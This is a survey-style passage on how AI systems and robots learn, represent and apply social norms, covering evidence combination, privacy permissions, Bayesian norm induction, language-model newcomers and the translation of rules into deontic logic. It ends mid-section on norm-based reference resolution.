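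To fill the slots, a parser first translates the sentence into concepts from a large ontology, and a set of rules then looks for an action, a place and a word that expresses a norm:

| Words in the sentence | Evaluation |
|---|---|
| Ought to, should, must, or a plain command | Obligatory |
| Can, may | Optional |
| Should not, must not, cannot, do not | Impermissible |

Olson and Forbus interpret "may" as "optional" rather than just "permitted". In standard deontic logic, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, but a speaker who thought the action was obligatory would normally have said so. The rules also help resolve ambiguous words. In "You can run in the park", "run" must refer to something people do, which excludes the sense in which water runs. But the table treats "should" and "must" alike, so it loses the differences in strength that Malle measured.

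People often contradict one another, so the program treats each sentence as evidence. It gives a weight of 0.9 to the evaluation that the speaker expressed and leaves 0.1 on the set of all three. To merge two pieces of evidence, it uses Dempster's rule:

m(C) = (sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) for all A and B whose intersection is C) / (1 − K)

K is the total weight of the pairs that contradict each other. Suppose a bus driver says "You may eat on the bus" and a friend says "You should not eat on the bus". The products are:

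- Optional: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- Impermissible: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- Undecided: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- Contradiction, K: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Dividing the first three by 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 gives about 0.47 for "optional", 0.47 for "impermissible" and 0.05 for "undecided". A second friend says "Do not eat on the bus", and the belief that eating is impermissible rises to 0.91. In Olson and Forbus's example, a stranger then says that one should eat on the bus, and a sign says that one can. "Optional" and "impermissible" then both have the interval [0.47, 0.48].

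The jump to 0.91 shows that Dempster's rule is a poor way to measure how divided a community is. The program accepts an evaluation once the centre of its interval reaches 0.9, so two friends who disagree with one bus driver are enough to establish a ban. Each additional statement multiplies the odds in favour of its side by roughly ten. If 60 people called eating on the bus optional and 40 called it impermissible, the program would be almost certain that it was optional. Sarathy and colleagues' averaging method would end up near 0.6, given enough answers in mixed order.

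Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that express a norm and 135 that do not, such as "Karli yelled in the library". They wrote some of the norm sentences themselves and simplified the others from sources such as etiquette books. The program recognised all 100 norms and wrongly found a norm in four of the other sentences. After training, it answered all 94 questions about the norms correctly. The rules therefore work on sentences of the expected form, but people in a real library would not keep to simple sentences with one action and one place.

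The program also has no way of rejecting a bad norm. Olson and Forbus warn that it could learn racial stereotypes or outdated ideas about gender the same way it learns table manners. They think an agent would need moral standards that do not depend on what a particular community says.

### Ambiguous statements and unreliable speakers

Evidence about norms can be ambiguous even when it is reliable. Olson and Forbus imagine a child who sees another child throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor. Nobody objects, so throwing them must be either optional or obligatory, but the child watching cannot tell which. With Dempster-Shafer theory, a learner can assign the weight of this evidence to the set {obligatory, optional} without dividing it between the two.

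Statements about norms can be ambiguous in the same way. "You don't have to whisper in the café" rules out a duty to whisper but leaves open whether whispering is optional or forbidden. Some speakers are also badly informed, and others say what they think is expected of them, so the hearer can give doubtful statements less weight.

Suppose a member of the library's staff makes the remark about the café, and the robot gives it a reliability of 0.8. A visitor who has never been there before says "You must whisper", and gets 0.4. The calculation is then:

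| | "You must whisper": 0.4 on {obligatory} | 0.6 undecided |
|---|---|---|
| "You don't have to": 0.8 on {optional, impermissible} | Contradiction: 0.32 | {optional, impermissible}: 0.48 |
| 0.2 undecided | {obligatory}: 0.08 | Undecided: 0.12 |

Dividing by 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 gives a belief of 0.71 that whispering is not required. The belief that it is required is 0.12, so the interval for "not required" is [0.71, 0.88].

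The hearer should never give a statement a reliability of 1. If the robot trusted the staff member completely, it would ignore everyone who disagreed, including the visitor, however many there were. Dempster's rule also assumes that pieces of evidence are independent. A robot that processed one remark twice would become more confident without learning anything new, so it has to record which statements it has already used.

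Choosing the reliability figures is harder than combining them. One proposal is for hearers to consider how often they would say what they really thought in the speaker's position. People can draw on their own experience for this, but a new robot doesn't have any.

### When people change their minds

Combining everybody's statements makes sense for learning a community's norms, but not for learning one person's wishes about their own affairs. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2025), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms*, give the example of Karli, who tells an agent not to share her medical records. When she marries, she says it may tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. When she later has children, she says it must share her health conditions with them. The agent should treat her new statements as changes to the old norm, not as conflicting evidence about it.

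Their system handles this by checking a plan against Karli's current wishes before the agent carries it out. The check is one of the plan's preconditions, so nobody has to rewrite the plan when she changes her mind. Anything she has not permitted counts as forbidden. A permission takes effect when its context applies, but a prohibition defeats it in either of two cases:

- Karli stated the prohibition later, and it covers everything that she had permitted.
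- The prohibition covers the action in question but not everything that she had permitted. In this case, the order of the statements makes no difference.

The results for Karli's statements are:

| Earlier statement | Later statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not share my medical records | You may tell my husband my prescriptions | The agent may tell him, but the rest stays private |
| You must share my health conditions with my children | Do not share my medical records | The agent may not tell anyone, including the children |
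| Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | You may share my medical records | The agent may share the records, but may not tell him the prescriptions |
| You may share my medical records | Do not upset my husband | The agent may share them unless doing so would upset him |

The rules favour prohibitions. A specific ban survives a later general permission (third row), but a later general ban overrides a specific permission (second row). This is sensible for medical records, since Karli can repeat a permission but cannot take back information the agent has revealed. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, add a version that permits everything by default, for harmless actions such as sitting down.

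They also built SocialBot, a program that people talk to through Microsoft Teams. Users tell it what they like and who may know. In one test dialogue, Plato says he likes juice and soda, tells SocialBot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, and then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot refuses to tell him. Neither statement fully covers the other, so the ban takes precedence where they overlap. Some listeners would have understood the second statement as an exception for juice.

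SocialBot gave the expected answer in all 1,536 synthetic dialogues, which covered every combination of statements that Olson and colleagues considered. They chose the expected answers themselves, so the result shows that the program follows its rules correctly, but not that users would agree with the rules. SocialBot also treats obligations as permissions. If Karli says that SocialBot must share her health conditions with her children, it may answer when they ask, but won't tell them unprompted.

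### Teaching a robot by correcting it

In 2020, Malle and colleagues proposed a method for teaching norms to robots that combines several kinds of evidence. For a robot that assists nurses, it would work like this:

1. Researchers collect norms from training materials, hospital manuals, interviews and surveys like the picture tasks. These form the robot's Starting Norm Base.
2. In a text-based game, the robot receives a task, such as delivering medication to a patient's room, and proposes a sequence of actions.
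3. People from the community tell it what is wrong with the proposal, and it corrects its norms.
4. The robot repeats the exercise in virtual reality, and starts work in the hospital once it follows the norms reliably.

A teacher can correct different kinds of mistakes. If the robot has misjudged its context, the teacher tells it where it is and perhaps which features to look for. If it is missing a norm, the teacher adds one, for example that it must ask the chief physician before collecting pain medication. If it gives a norm the wrong strength, it may, for example, enter a patient's room through an open door without first announcing itself. The teacher then only has to say which of the two actions is more important.

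The game is meant to help especially with prohibitions. A robot rarely learns what is forbidden by watching people, because a well-behaved community commits few violations. Teachers may also fail to mention prohibitions, since participants in the picture studies listed fewer of them than prescriptions. When a robot proposes something forbidden, its teachers have a reason to state the rule, and the proposal harms nobody because the action takes place only in the game.

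The robot can also learn to balance its norms against its task. Malle and colleagues treat efficiency as another norm, with a strength of perhaps 0.3 on a scale from −1 (strongly prohibited) to 1 (strongly prescribed). If the robot hurries past a patient who has asked a question, a teacher can correct this as they would any other misplaced priority. The robot can also compare what different teachers say and ask about inconsistencies. Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the full method, so it is unclear how many corrections a robot would need.

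### Inferring norms from what people give up

An observer who knows what people want can learn about prohibitions even if nobody breaks them. If a hungry person walks around an apple tree, there may be a rule against picking the apples. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, build a learner on this idea. It assumes that everybody else knows the same norms and mostly follows them while pursuing their own goals. It then updates the probability of each possible norm using Bayes' rule:

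P(norm | actions) ∝ P(actions | norm) × P(norm)

To estimate P(actions | norm), the learner works out what an agent would do if it wanted apples and obeyed the norm. Each norm starts with a probability of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent passes up a neighbour's apple with probability 0.9 if taking it is forbidden, and 0.3 if it is not. Each apple passed up then multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. After six, the odds are 3⁶ / 19, or about 38 to 1. This is a probability of 97%, above the 95% at which the learner starts to follow a norm. If it then saw an agent take a neighbour's apple, the odds would fall by a factor of 0.7 / 0.1 = 7, and the probability would drop to about 85%.

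Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the learner in a simulated world with apple orchards, private territories and a river that gradually fills with dirt. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as a duty for cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty. The learner learned most of these norms within 300 time steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions of steps.

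By the end, the learner had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. That share had fallen from 47% a quarter of the way through, so more observation made the problem worse. Some of the errors came from coincidence. The river never became more than 55% dirty because the cleaner kept cleaning it, so the learner never saw anyone move when it was dirtier than that, and concluded that moving was then forbidden. Other errors arose because the learner updated each norm separately. If agents clean the river whenever it is more than 30% dirty, they also clean it when it is more than 40% dirty, so the learner may accept both rules.

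The learner had the opposite problem with a duty that was hard to fulfil. Farmers had to pay cleaners in apples but had to catch up with the cleaners first, so they missed many payments. The learner therefore gave the norm an average probability of only 0.4, whereas a person would probably have noticed that the farmers were trying to pay.

In another experiment, older agents died and new ones that did not know the norms replaced them. The ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because everyone followed it and newcomers could learn from all of them. Duties tied to a role often disappeared, even with lifespans of 600 steps, because a young cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch. This suggests that how easily a norm can be observed depends on how many people it applies to and whether the observer can tell that they would otherwise have acted differently,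 so prohibitions are not always harder to observe than obligations. An observer in the simulation can tell this because everybody wants apples, but a robot in a library cannot tell which silent readers would like to talk.

### What each learner has to know already

All these methods start with a good deal of knowledge that somebody else has supplied:

| Method | Contexts | Actions or norms | Form of the evidence |
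|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty intervals | Library and boardroom, and how sure the agent is of being in each | Six candidate actions for each place | Yes or no for each action |
| Norm frames | Places in the ontology | Actions in the ontology | Sentences that match the rules |
| SocialBot | Facts about the conversation | Sharing a preference | Sentences of a few set types |
| Robot teaching, first version | The teacher names the starting context | A fixed repertoire | Corrections of a few set types |
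| Bayesian rule induction | Features such as dirt, territory and role | 68 candidate norms | Every action of every agent |

The learner mostly chooses among options that it can already represent. Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm can learn whether talking is permitted in a library, but it cannot discover that whispering deserves a separate norm. The Bayesian learner can find the level of dirt at which cleaners have to act, but only because the designers listed seven possible levels. Norm frames are more flexible because the ontology contains many actions and places, but a speaker still has to use a sentence pattern that the rules cover.

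Contexts are even harder to learn. None of these systems has discovered a new context, such as a book sale in a reading room. Malle and colleagues intend later versions of their robot to do so with teachers' help.

### Language models as newcomers

Language models can express almost any norm in words, so they do not need a list of candidate norms. Wynn and colleagues tested whether a model can work out an unfamiliar norm by interacting with a group that follows it. In their experiments, a newcomer joins two other models to discuss difficult exam questions. The group has a hidden norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response" instead of sharing their reasoning. Learning the norm helps the newcomer answer more questions correctly.

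A newcomer agent given only a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the norms, even when it used a leading model. It did much better with an added component that looked for a norm and edited the agent's messages to fit it, but its results still varied with the type of norm and the model the component used.

The newcomers also copied habits unrelated to the norm. In one case, the group required a certain symbol and also happened to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer inferred that all four were compulsory. Children also copy unnecessary actions, but according to Wynn and colleagues they do so because they take the actions for norms, and they copy less when it puts them at a disadvantage. The models kept copying even when penalised for it. Components that attended to which messages the group had refused to answer copied somewhat less, which makes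 sense because only a refusal distinguishes a norm from a habit.

*NormGym* (2026) also finds that language-model agents make poor use of social evidence. Their beliefs about the norms improve early and then level off, even though violations and sanctions continue. One agent held a mistaken belief while other agents made 173 permitted moves that contradicted it, and corrected the belief only after breaking the norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner would probably have needed only a few of those moves, if the correct norm was on its list of candidates. It could not have learned to say "brimble", because no designer would have thought to put that norm on the list.

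## Translating natural-language rules into deontic formulas

A language model can work with a norm in ordinary words, but a theorem prover or a monitor needs a formula. Translating even a short, clear rule into a formula requires many decisions.

### A rule about dirty plates

Suppose that a shared house has this rule on its fridge: "Residents must not leave used crockery in the kitchen overnight unless the dishwasher is running." Most people would know how to follow it. A household robot that monitors it needs something like this record:

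| Field | Translation | What the translator had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic type | Prohibition | "Must not" states a duty and not just advice |
| Addressee | The resident who last used the item | Which resident answers for which plate |
| Object | Any plate, bowl, cup or glass with food or drink on it | Glasses count as crockery but pans do not, and a rinsed cup is no longer "used" |
| Activation condition | At 11 p.m. the item is in the kitchen and the dishwasher is not running | When the night starts, and at what moment the dishwasher has to be running |
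| Forbidden outcome | The item is still dirty and in the kitchen at 6 a.m. | When the night ends, and that clearing up at 2 a.m. is good enough |
| Exception | Part of the activation condition | It covers all the crockery, not only what is in the machine |
| Sanction | None | Nothing, since the rule does not mention one |

As a formula that the robot checks at 11 p.m., the norm becomes:

dirty(C), in(C, kitchen), last_user(R, C), ¬running(dishwasher) ⇒ F leave_overnight(R, C)

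A constitutive norm then specifies that R has left C overnight if C is still dirty and in the kitchen at 6 a.m. Neither time appears in the English sentence. Because the rule mentions only the kitchen, a resident who carries dirty plates to a bedroom complies with the norm, which is probably not what its author wanted.

The exception is the hardest part to translate because the English fits two versions. Suppose that at 11 p.m. the dishwasher is running with Maya's plate inside, while Leo's bowl is on the counter. Under this translation, neither of them has done anything wrong. A stricter translation would replace ¬running(dishwasher) with ¬(running(dishwasher) ∧ in(C, dishwasher)), which exempts only the crockery in the machine, so Leo would have to wash his bowl. The lenient version makes sense if the machine is full and the bowl is waiting for the next load.

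The translator also has to choose a form for the exception. Defeasible logic, a rule-based logic in which one rule can override another, would allow two separate rules:

- r₁: dirty(C), in(C, kitchen), last_user(R, C) ⇒ F leave_overnight(R, C)
- r₂: running(dishwasher) ⇒ P leave_overnight(R, C)
- r₂ > r₁, meaning that r₂ wins if both apply

The word "unless" does not settle whether a single formula or two rules is the right translation. Both give the same answer about Leo's bowl until the landlord bans leaving food out at night. With the single formula, the house rule is inactive while the dishwasher runs, so the ban applies without conflict. With two rules, Leo has an explicit permission that conflicts with the ban, and somebody has to rank them.

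### What "must" means

"Must" can express a duty ("You must wash up by 11 p.m."), a conclusion from evidence ("That must be Leo's bowl") or a recommendation ("You must try the soup"). Only the duty should be translated with the obligation operator O. "Should" is just as variable. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) quotes a sentence from a dataset for training language models, "A picnic list should include items such as sandwiches", which gives nobody a duty.

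The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed the standard account of this variety in the late 1970s and early 1980s. On this account, "must" has one meaning with two gaps, which the context fills:

- The modal base is a set of facts that speaker and hearer take for granted. It determines which possible worlds are under consideration.
- The ordering source is a set of standards that ranks those worlds. One world is at least as good as another if it meets every standard that the other meets.

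"Must p" is true if p is true in all the best worlds of the modal base, and "may p" is true if p is true in at least one of them. (This simplified version assumes that there always are best worlds.)

If somebody says "The dishwasher must be running" on hearing a hum from the kitchen, the modal base contains the hum and the ordering source contains what normally happens in kitchens. The sentence is true if the dishwasher is running in all the most normal worlds with that hum. If a resident says it while explaining what has to happen by 11 p.m., the modal base contains the circumstances of the house and the ordering source contains the house rules. The sentence can then be true even if the dishwasher is off.

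In standard deontic logic, the obligation operator O always refers to the same relation between a world and its ideal alternatives, and a logician who needs another kind of modality adds another operator. Governatori, for example, uses separate symbols for weak and strong permission. Fixed operators suit a theorem prover, because a symbol has to keep its meaning from one line of a proof to the next, but they require the translator to settle the context before writing the formula.

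On Kratzer's account, translating a rule requires settling which facts the speaker takes for granted and whose rules the speaker has in mind. If the house requires quiet from 10 p.m. and the city from 11 p.m., a single operator O would merge the two sets of rules, while separate operators such as O_house and O_city keep them distinct. But the account gives no procedure for finding out which context a speaker intends.

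### "If", "unless" and missing people

For Kratzer, an "if" clause usually restricts the modal by adding a fact to the modal base, rather than connecting two sentences. "If the dishwasher is full, you must wash up by hand" is true if you wash up by hand in the best of the worlds where the dishwasher is full. This is essentially the truth condition of the dyadic operator O(q | p), and it explains why translators have trouble when they combine a one-place O with the material arrow. A monitor also needs factual detachment, which the dyadic operator lacks, so its designer would still store the sentence as a triggered rule.

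The same account explains why the translator of the crockery rule had a choice in how to formalise "unless". The "unless" clause restricts "must not" to the worlds where the dishwasher is not running. It doesn't specify what the residents may do when it is running, so the reader adds any permission to leave crockery out then.

Passive sentences such as "Used crockery must be cleared away by 11 p.m." leave out who has the duty. Park and colleagues include the difference between such impersonal obligations and personal ones, such as "You must submit the report", among the things that are difficult to capture in symbolic deontic logic. A logician can put O in front of "the crockery is cleared away", but the resulting formula doesn't identify whom a monitor should hold responsible if a bowl is still dirty after the deadline.

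Vague terms such as "used" need somebody with the authority to interpret them. Courts sometimes do this by setting numerical limits. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a Chinese drug law that refers to a "relatively large quantity". For drugs such as MDMA, the Supreme People's Court has interpreted this as more than 20 but less than 100 grams, which a program can check. A shared house usually has no such authority, so the translator's guess about whether a rinsed cup counts as "used" stands until somebody objects.

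### Tea or coffee

If a host says "You may have tea or coffee", guests understand that they may have tea and that they may have coffee. Philosophers call this free choice permission, and standard deontic logic does not support the inference. Let t stand for having tea and c for having coffee. P(t ∨ c) is true if the guest has tea or coffee in at least one ideal world, so it can be true even if coffee is forbidden.

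An obvious repair is to add the principle that P(t ∨ c) implies both Pt and Pc. But this has terrible results. Let w stand for leaving the tap running all night:

1. Pt (you may have tea)
2. P(t ∨ w) (from 1, since any world with tea is a world with tea or a running tap)
3. Pw (from 2 by the new principle)

Permission to have tea would therefore imply permission to do anything. Step 2 relies on the same kind of weakening as Ross's paradox. One could block the argument by giving up that inference, but this would also rule out other inferences that an agent needs.

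A translator can avoid the problem by writing Pt ∧ Pc, but has to recognize when the "or" offers a choice. Somebody who says "You may have tea or coffee, but I forget which" is reporting a permission without knowing its content, so the right formula is P(t ∨ c). Even a real offer leaves open whether a guest may have both drinks, and so does Pt ∧ Pc.

### Parsing regulations

Early attempts to automate the translation used grammatical parsers. Wyner and Governatori (2013), in *A Study on Translating Regulatory Rules from Natural Language to Defeasible Logic*, tested this approach on rules about complaints from Australia's telecommunications consumer code. They first edited the text by hand, removing lists, subordinate clauses and cross-references, which left five sentences totalling 125 words. Then they ran the sentences through C&C/Boxer, a program that parses English and produces a logical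 representation, and compared the output with defeasible logic rules they had written themselves.

The program parsed all five sentences, but the one example that they discuss in detail went wrong. The sentence was "Suppliers must provide a means for the consumer to monitor the complaint's progress". The program represented the supplier as the one who does the monitoring, and treated "progress" as the place where it happens. It did give "must" scope over the whole sentence, as it should. The handwritten rule was:

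complaint(X), complaint_acknowledgment(X) ⇒ [OM] customer_monitor_progress(X)

OM is an obligation to maintain a state over a period. This rule is easier to use, but it omits the supplier, who bears the obligation. It also requires that somebody has acknowledged the complaint, a condition that is not in the original sentence. Wyner and Governatori reported no scores because there was no agreed set of correct translations to score against. They ended up unsure whether the handwritten rules were the right target for the parser.

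### Labelling sentences

Other researchers tried the easier task of labelling each sentence as an obligation, a prohibition or something else. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Michos (2018), in *Obligation and Prohibition Extraction Using Hierarchical RNNs*, trained neural networks on clauses from 100 service agreements. Law students labelled the clauses, and a paralegal checked every label.

Contracts often put the modal word in a different clause from the action. One agreement had the introduction "A Party shall not directly solicit the employment of:" followed by a list of types of employee. The items on the list are prohibitions although they contain no "shall" and no "not". A network that read one clause at a time did badly on such items. A hierarchical network, which first summarised each clause and then read the summaries of a whole section in order, did much better:

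| Class | One clause at a time (F1) | Whole section (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Prohibition | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Obligation in a list | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Prohibition in a list | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Average of all six classes | 0.70 | 0.89 |

F1 combines precision (the share of the network's labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). The test set had only 19 prohibitions in lists, so the scores for that class are rough estimates.

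A single label is too crude for a sentence that affects two parties. "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" gives the tenant an obligation and the landlord an entitlement. *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language* (Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces LexDeMod, a dataset whose labels are relative to a party. It covers 7,092 sentences from 23 leases and has six labels: obligation, entitlement, prohibition, permission, no obligation and no entitlement.

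The annotators also marked the words that expressed each meaning. "Shall" made up 44.6% of the marked phrases and appeared with obligations, entitlements and the absence of either. About a fifth contained no modal verb, for example "agrees" or "represents and warrants". Agreement among the three main annotators was 0.65 (Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Sancheti and colleagues call this substantial for such a complex task, but it means that careful readers fairly often disagree even about the label.

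DeonticBERT (2023) adapted BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. According to Park and colleagues, it uses a template to turn the classification into a fill-in-the-blank task, then converts the predicted deontic keyword back into a label. Its developers reported an F1 score of 0.89 on material that included German tenancy law.

These classifiers can help a lawyer find the important clauses in a long contract, but a monitor needs much more information. For the crockery rule, a perfect classifier would output "prohibition", which fills in only the first row of the table.

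### Recovering the conditions

Large language models can attempt the whole rule. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, returned to the Australian telecommunications code. They split part of its chapter on complaints into 22 short passages and prompted models to turn these into defeasible rules, with three worked examples in the prompt. They then compared the output with 52 rules written by experts:

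| Model | Rules written | Conclusion matches an expert rule | Conclusion and conditions both match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 | 42 | 32 |
| o3 | 57 | 44 | 36 |
| GPT-4o with extra training on similar passages | 45 | 41 | 36 |

The models chose the right deontic operator every time in this comparison, so a test of the operators alone would have given them perfect scores. The conditions were much harder. GPT-4o without extra training got everything but the conditions right in ten rules. The best-balanced system, in the last row, had a precision of 36/45 = 80% and a recall of 36/52 = 69%.

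Exceptions also caused mistakes. Under one clause, a supplier may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. One translation listed all the circumstances in which the supplier may close a complaint but left out the general ban on closing one. Another included the ban but repeated every exception among the ban's conditions, which is unnecessary in defeasible logic because the permissions already override the ban.

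All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the scoring is limited because the experts left out one of the code's requirements, that suppliers explain their priorities to customers who want a complaint treated as urgent. Models that included this requirement lost points, even though their answers were more complete.

Experts also disagree. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. About 3% of their rules matched in meaning when they worked independently, and between 26% and 53% matched after they agreed on a common vocabulary. A model that matches 69% of one team's rules may therefore be about as close to that team as another expert would be, though the texts and scoring differ. The practical reason to use models is that an experienced coder translates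 only four or five pages a day.

### Adding a prover

Several recent systems divide the work between a language model, which writes the formulas, and a separate program that checks them. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), a model translates traffic rules into the logic programming language Prolog in four stages:

1. It identifies who does what to whom, and whether the rule expresses a duty, a prohibition or a permission.
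2. It writes out the unstated context in plain language, for example that the line marking on a road makes it illegal to cross into the oncoming lane to overtake.
3. It maps the result to logical predicates.
4. It outputs the finished Prolog code.

In the second stage, a model would decide when "overnight" begins. Writing such decisions in plain language is a good idea because people who cannot read Prolog can then object to them.

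*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that a language model translate law into a programming language with built-in types for obligation, permission and prohibition. It treats the translation as unreliable, since the same text may produce different programs, and separates it from a small trusted core that contains no language model. In *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, two agents independently extract the facts of a case, and a solver checks these facts against constraints that represent the statutes.

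The checker needs a logic, and most such systems fix one in advance. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* instead varies it. The study uses 103 short arguments, each with premises, a conclusion and an explanation that is supposed to connect them. Nearly half concern medical ethics, and the others cover classical logic, common sense, default assumptions and the relations between obligation and permission. Each argument goes through the same steps:

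1. A language model translates the argument into the chosen logic.
2. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks that the formulas are well formed and the premises consistent.
3. It tries to prove the conclusion.
4. If the proof fails, the model sees where it failed, revises the explanation and tries again, up to three times.

One prover can handle all the logics because the study translates them into higher-order logic, as Benzmüller and colleagues do. The results were:

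| Logic | Valid, GPT-4o | Valid, DeepSeek | Syntax errors, GPT-4o | Syntax errors, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 40% | 43% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Standard deontic logic | 78% | 77% | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| Dyadic logic with ranked worlds | 51% | 60% | 12.6% | 16.5% |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | 75% | 61% | 5.8% | 19.4% |

(The paper prints the 60% as "6019.0", but 62 of 103 cases is 60.19%.)

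First-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some", did best on common sense but worst overall. It has no deontic operators, so the model has to add even the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Standard deontic logic's success is more surprising, because it handles Chisholm's example so badly. Its simple notation probably helped, and the dataset has no category for contrary-to-duty obligations, where this logic would be expected to fail.

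A "valid" result shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises given to the prover, which may include ones the model added. In one case, a patient with a high fever is too confused to make decisions and refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. The premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that one ought to treat the patient. Only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a proof, after the model added the premise that when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence. The proof is correct, but the added premise contains the whole ethical judgement, and the prover did not check whether that premise is true or supported by the original ones.

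### Comparing translations

A prover can be more useful when it has two translations to compare. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) asked nine leading models to formalise ten provisions of European Union law as trees of conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations. One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched the conditions that meant the same thing, and a solver then searched for cases in which two trees gave different results. Of the 304 pairs that had enough in common to compare, about half gave different results in at least one case. Pairs that shared more of their structure were, if anything, slightly less likely to give the same results in every case.

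One case concerned a system that infers people's race from their faces and is sold to the police. The EU's AI Act bans such systems but has an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models treated the exception as covering any use by law enforcement, while four others also required that the data had been lawfully acquired. Lawyers disagree about the same clause, so the split was not simply a mistake by half the models. In another case, one model wrongly turned a rule about who bears the burden of proof into an extra condition for a contract term to be unfair.

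The models were given only the text of each provision, without the definitions, guidelines and court decisions that a lawyer would consult, and some disagreements might disappear if the models had that material. Vernie and Grabmair also point out that the method cannot find errors that the translations share.

A solver comparing the two versions of the crockery rule would quickly find the case where the dishwasher is running and Leo's bowl is on the counter. The residents could then decide whether that is allowed, without reading any formulas. But both versions let people hide dirty plates in their bedrooms, so the comparison would never reveal that case.

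## Using norms to work out what a speaker means

Listeners often use norms they already know to interpret a sentence, which is the reverse of translating a sentence into the norm it expresses. Suppose someone in a shared kitchen says "Pass me a mug", and there are three within reach, one clean and two with leftover coffee. If the speaker is about to serve coffee, they want the clean mug, because people should serve drinks in clean mugs. If they are clearing up after a party, they want a dirty one. The words and the mugs are the same in both cases, but different norms apply. In norm-based reference resolution, a listener uses the norms that apply in the situation to work out which object the speaker means.

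### From a request to a mug

Suppose that the speaker is clearing up and says "Pass me the mug", while Leo is still drinking from one of the two dirty mugs. A robot could work out which mug to pass in six steps:

1. Find the candidates. All three objects are mugs, so the noun excludes none of them.
2. Recognise the task. An open dishwasher and a stack of plates suggest that the speaker is clearing up.
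3. Activate the norms, either by loading those of the whole context or by letting single features trigger them. Here, one should wash dirty items and should not take items that somebody is using.
4. Filter the candidates. The duty to wash dirty items favours the two dirty mugs, and the ban on taking items in use excludes Leo's.
5. Resolve any conflicts. If Leo's mug is about to fall off the table, the robot has a reason to take it and a reason to leave it, so it needs a ranking or another way to decide.
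6. Choose or ask. If one candidate is left, the robot passes it. If several are left, it can ask which one the speaker means, although "a mug" would allow it to take any of them.

In step 4, prohibitions exclude candidates, while prescriptions give the robot a reason to prefer some candidates over others. A ban on serving coffee in dirty mugs excludes the dirty mugs when someone asks for coffee. The duty to wash dirty items gives the robot a reason to prefer dirty mugs when asked to wash a mug, but it doesn't exclude clean ones, since washing them is pointless but permitted.

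The method also assumes that speakers want what the norms allow. A guest who asks for "the mug" may want a refill in one they have already used. Norms are therefore only evidence about what a speaker means, and a pointing finger or an earlier remark can outweigh them.

### The knife or the tomato

*On Resolving Ambiguous Anaphoric Expressions in Imperative Discourse* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2019) describes an early system of this kind, which works out what the pronoun "it" refers to. In one example, someone tells a robot to pick up a knife, cut a tomato and then "pass it to me". "It" is probably the knife if the speaker is washing dishes, or the tomato if they are cooking.

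The system considers whether the robot can pass each object, whether it should, and whether the speaker intends it to. A separate logic program handles each question and divides a weight of 1 among the candidates. For a speaker who is washing dishes, the weights are:

| Question | Knife | Tomato | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the robot pass it? | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Should the robot pass it? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
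| Does the speaker intend it? | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Dempster's rule then combines the weights. For "can" and "should", the knife gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7 and the contradiction gets 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Dividing 0.7 by 1 − 0.3 gives the knife a final weight of 1, which represents certainty that "it" refers to the knife.

This is the right answer, but what the robot can do had no influence on it. A weight of 1 overrides any evidence that doesn't completely contradict it. In another example, "Put it in the bowl", the "can" program favored the knife over the tomato by 0.52 to 0.21, and the system still selected the tomato with certainty. A mistaken norm with a weight of 1 would override other evidence in the same way. Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources of evidence are independent, but the "should" and "intend" programs share the rules about which objects each task requires, so their agreement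 is not independent evidence.

Sarathy and Scheutz wrote the rules by hand and told the system what the speaker was doing. They presented the system as a proof of concept and left open how a robot would learn such rules.

### Shoes, spoons and seats

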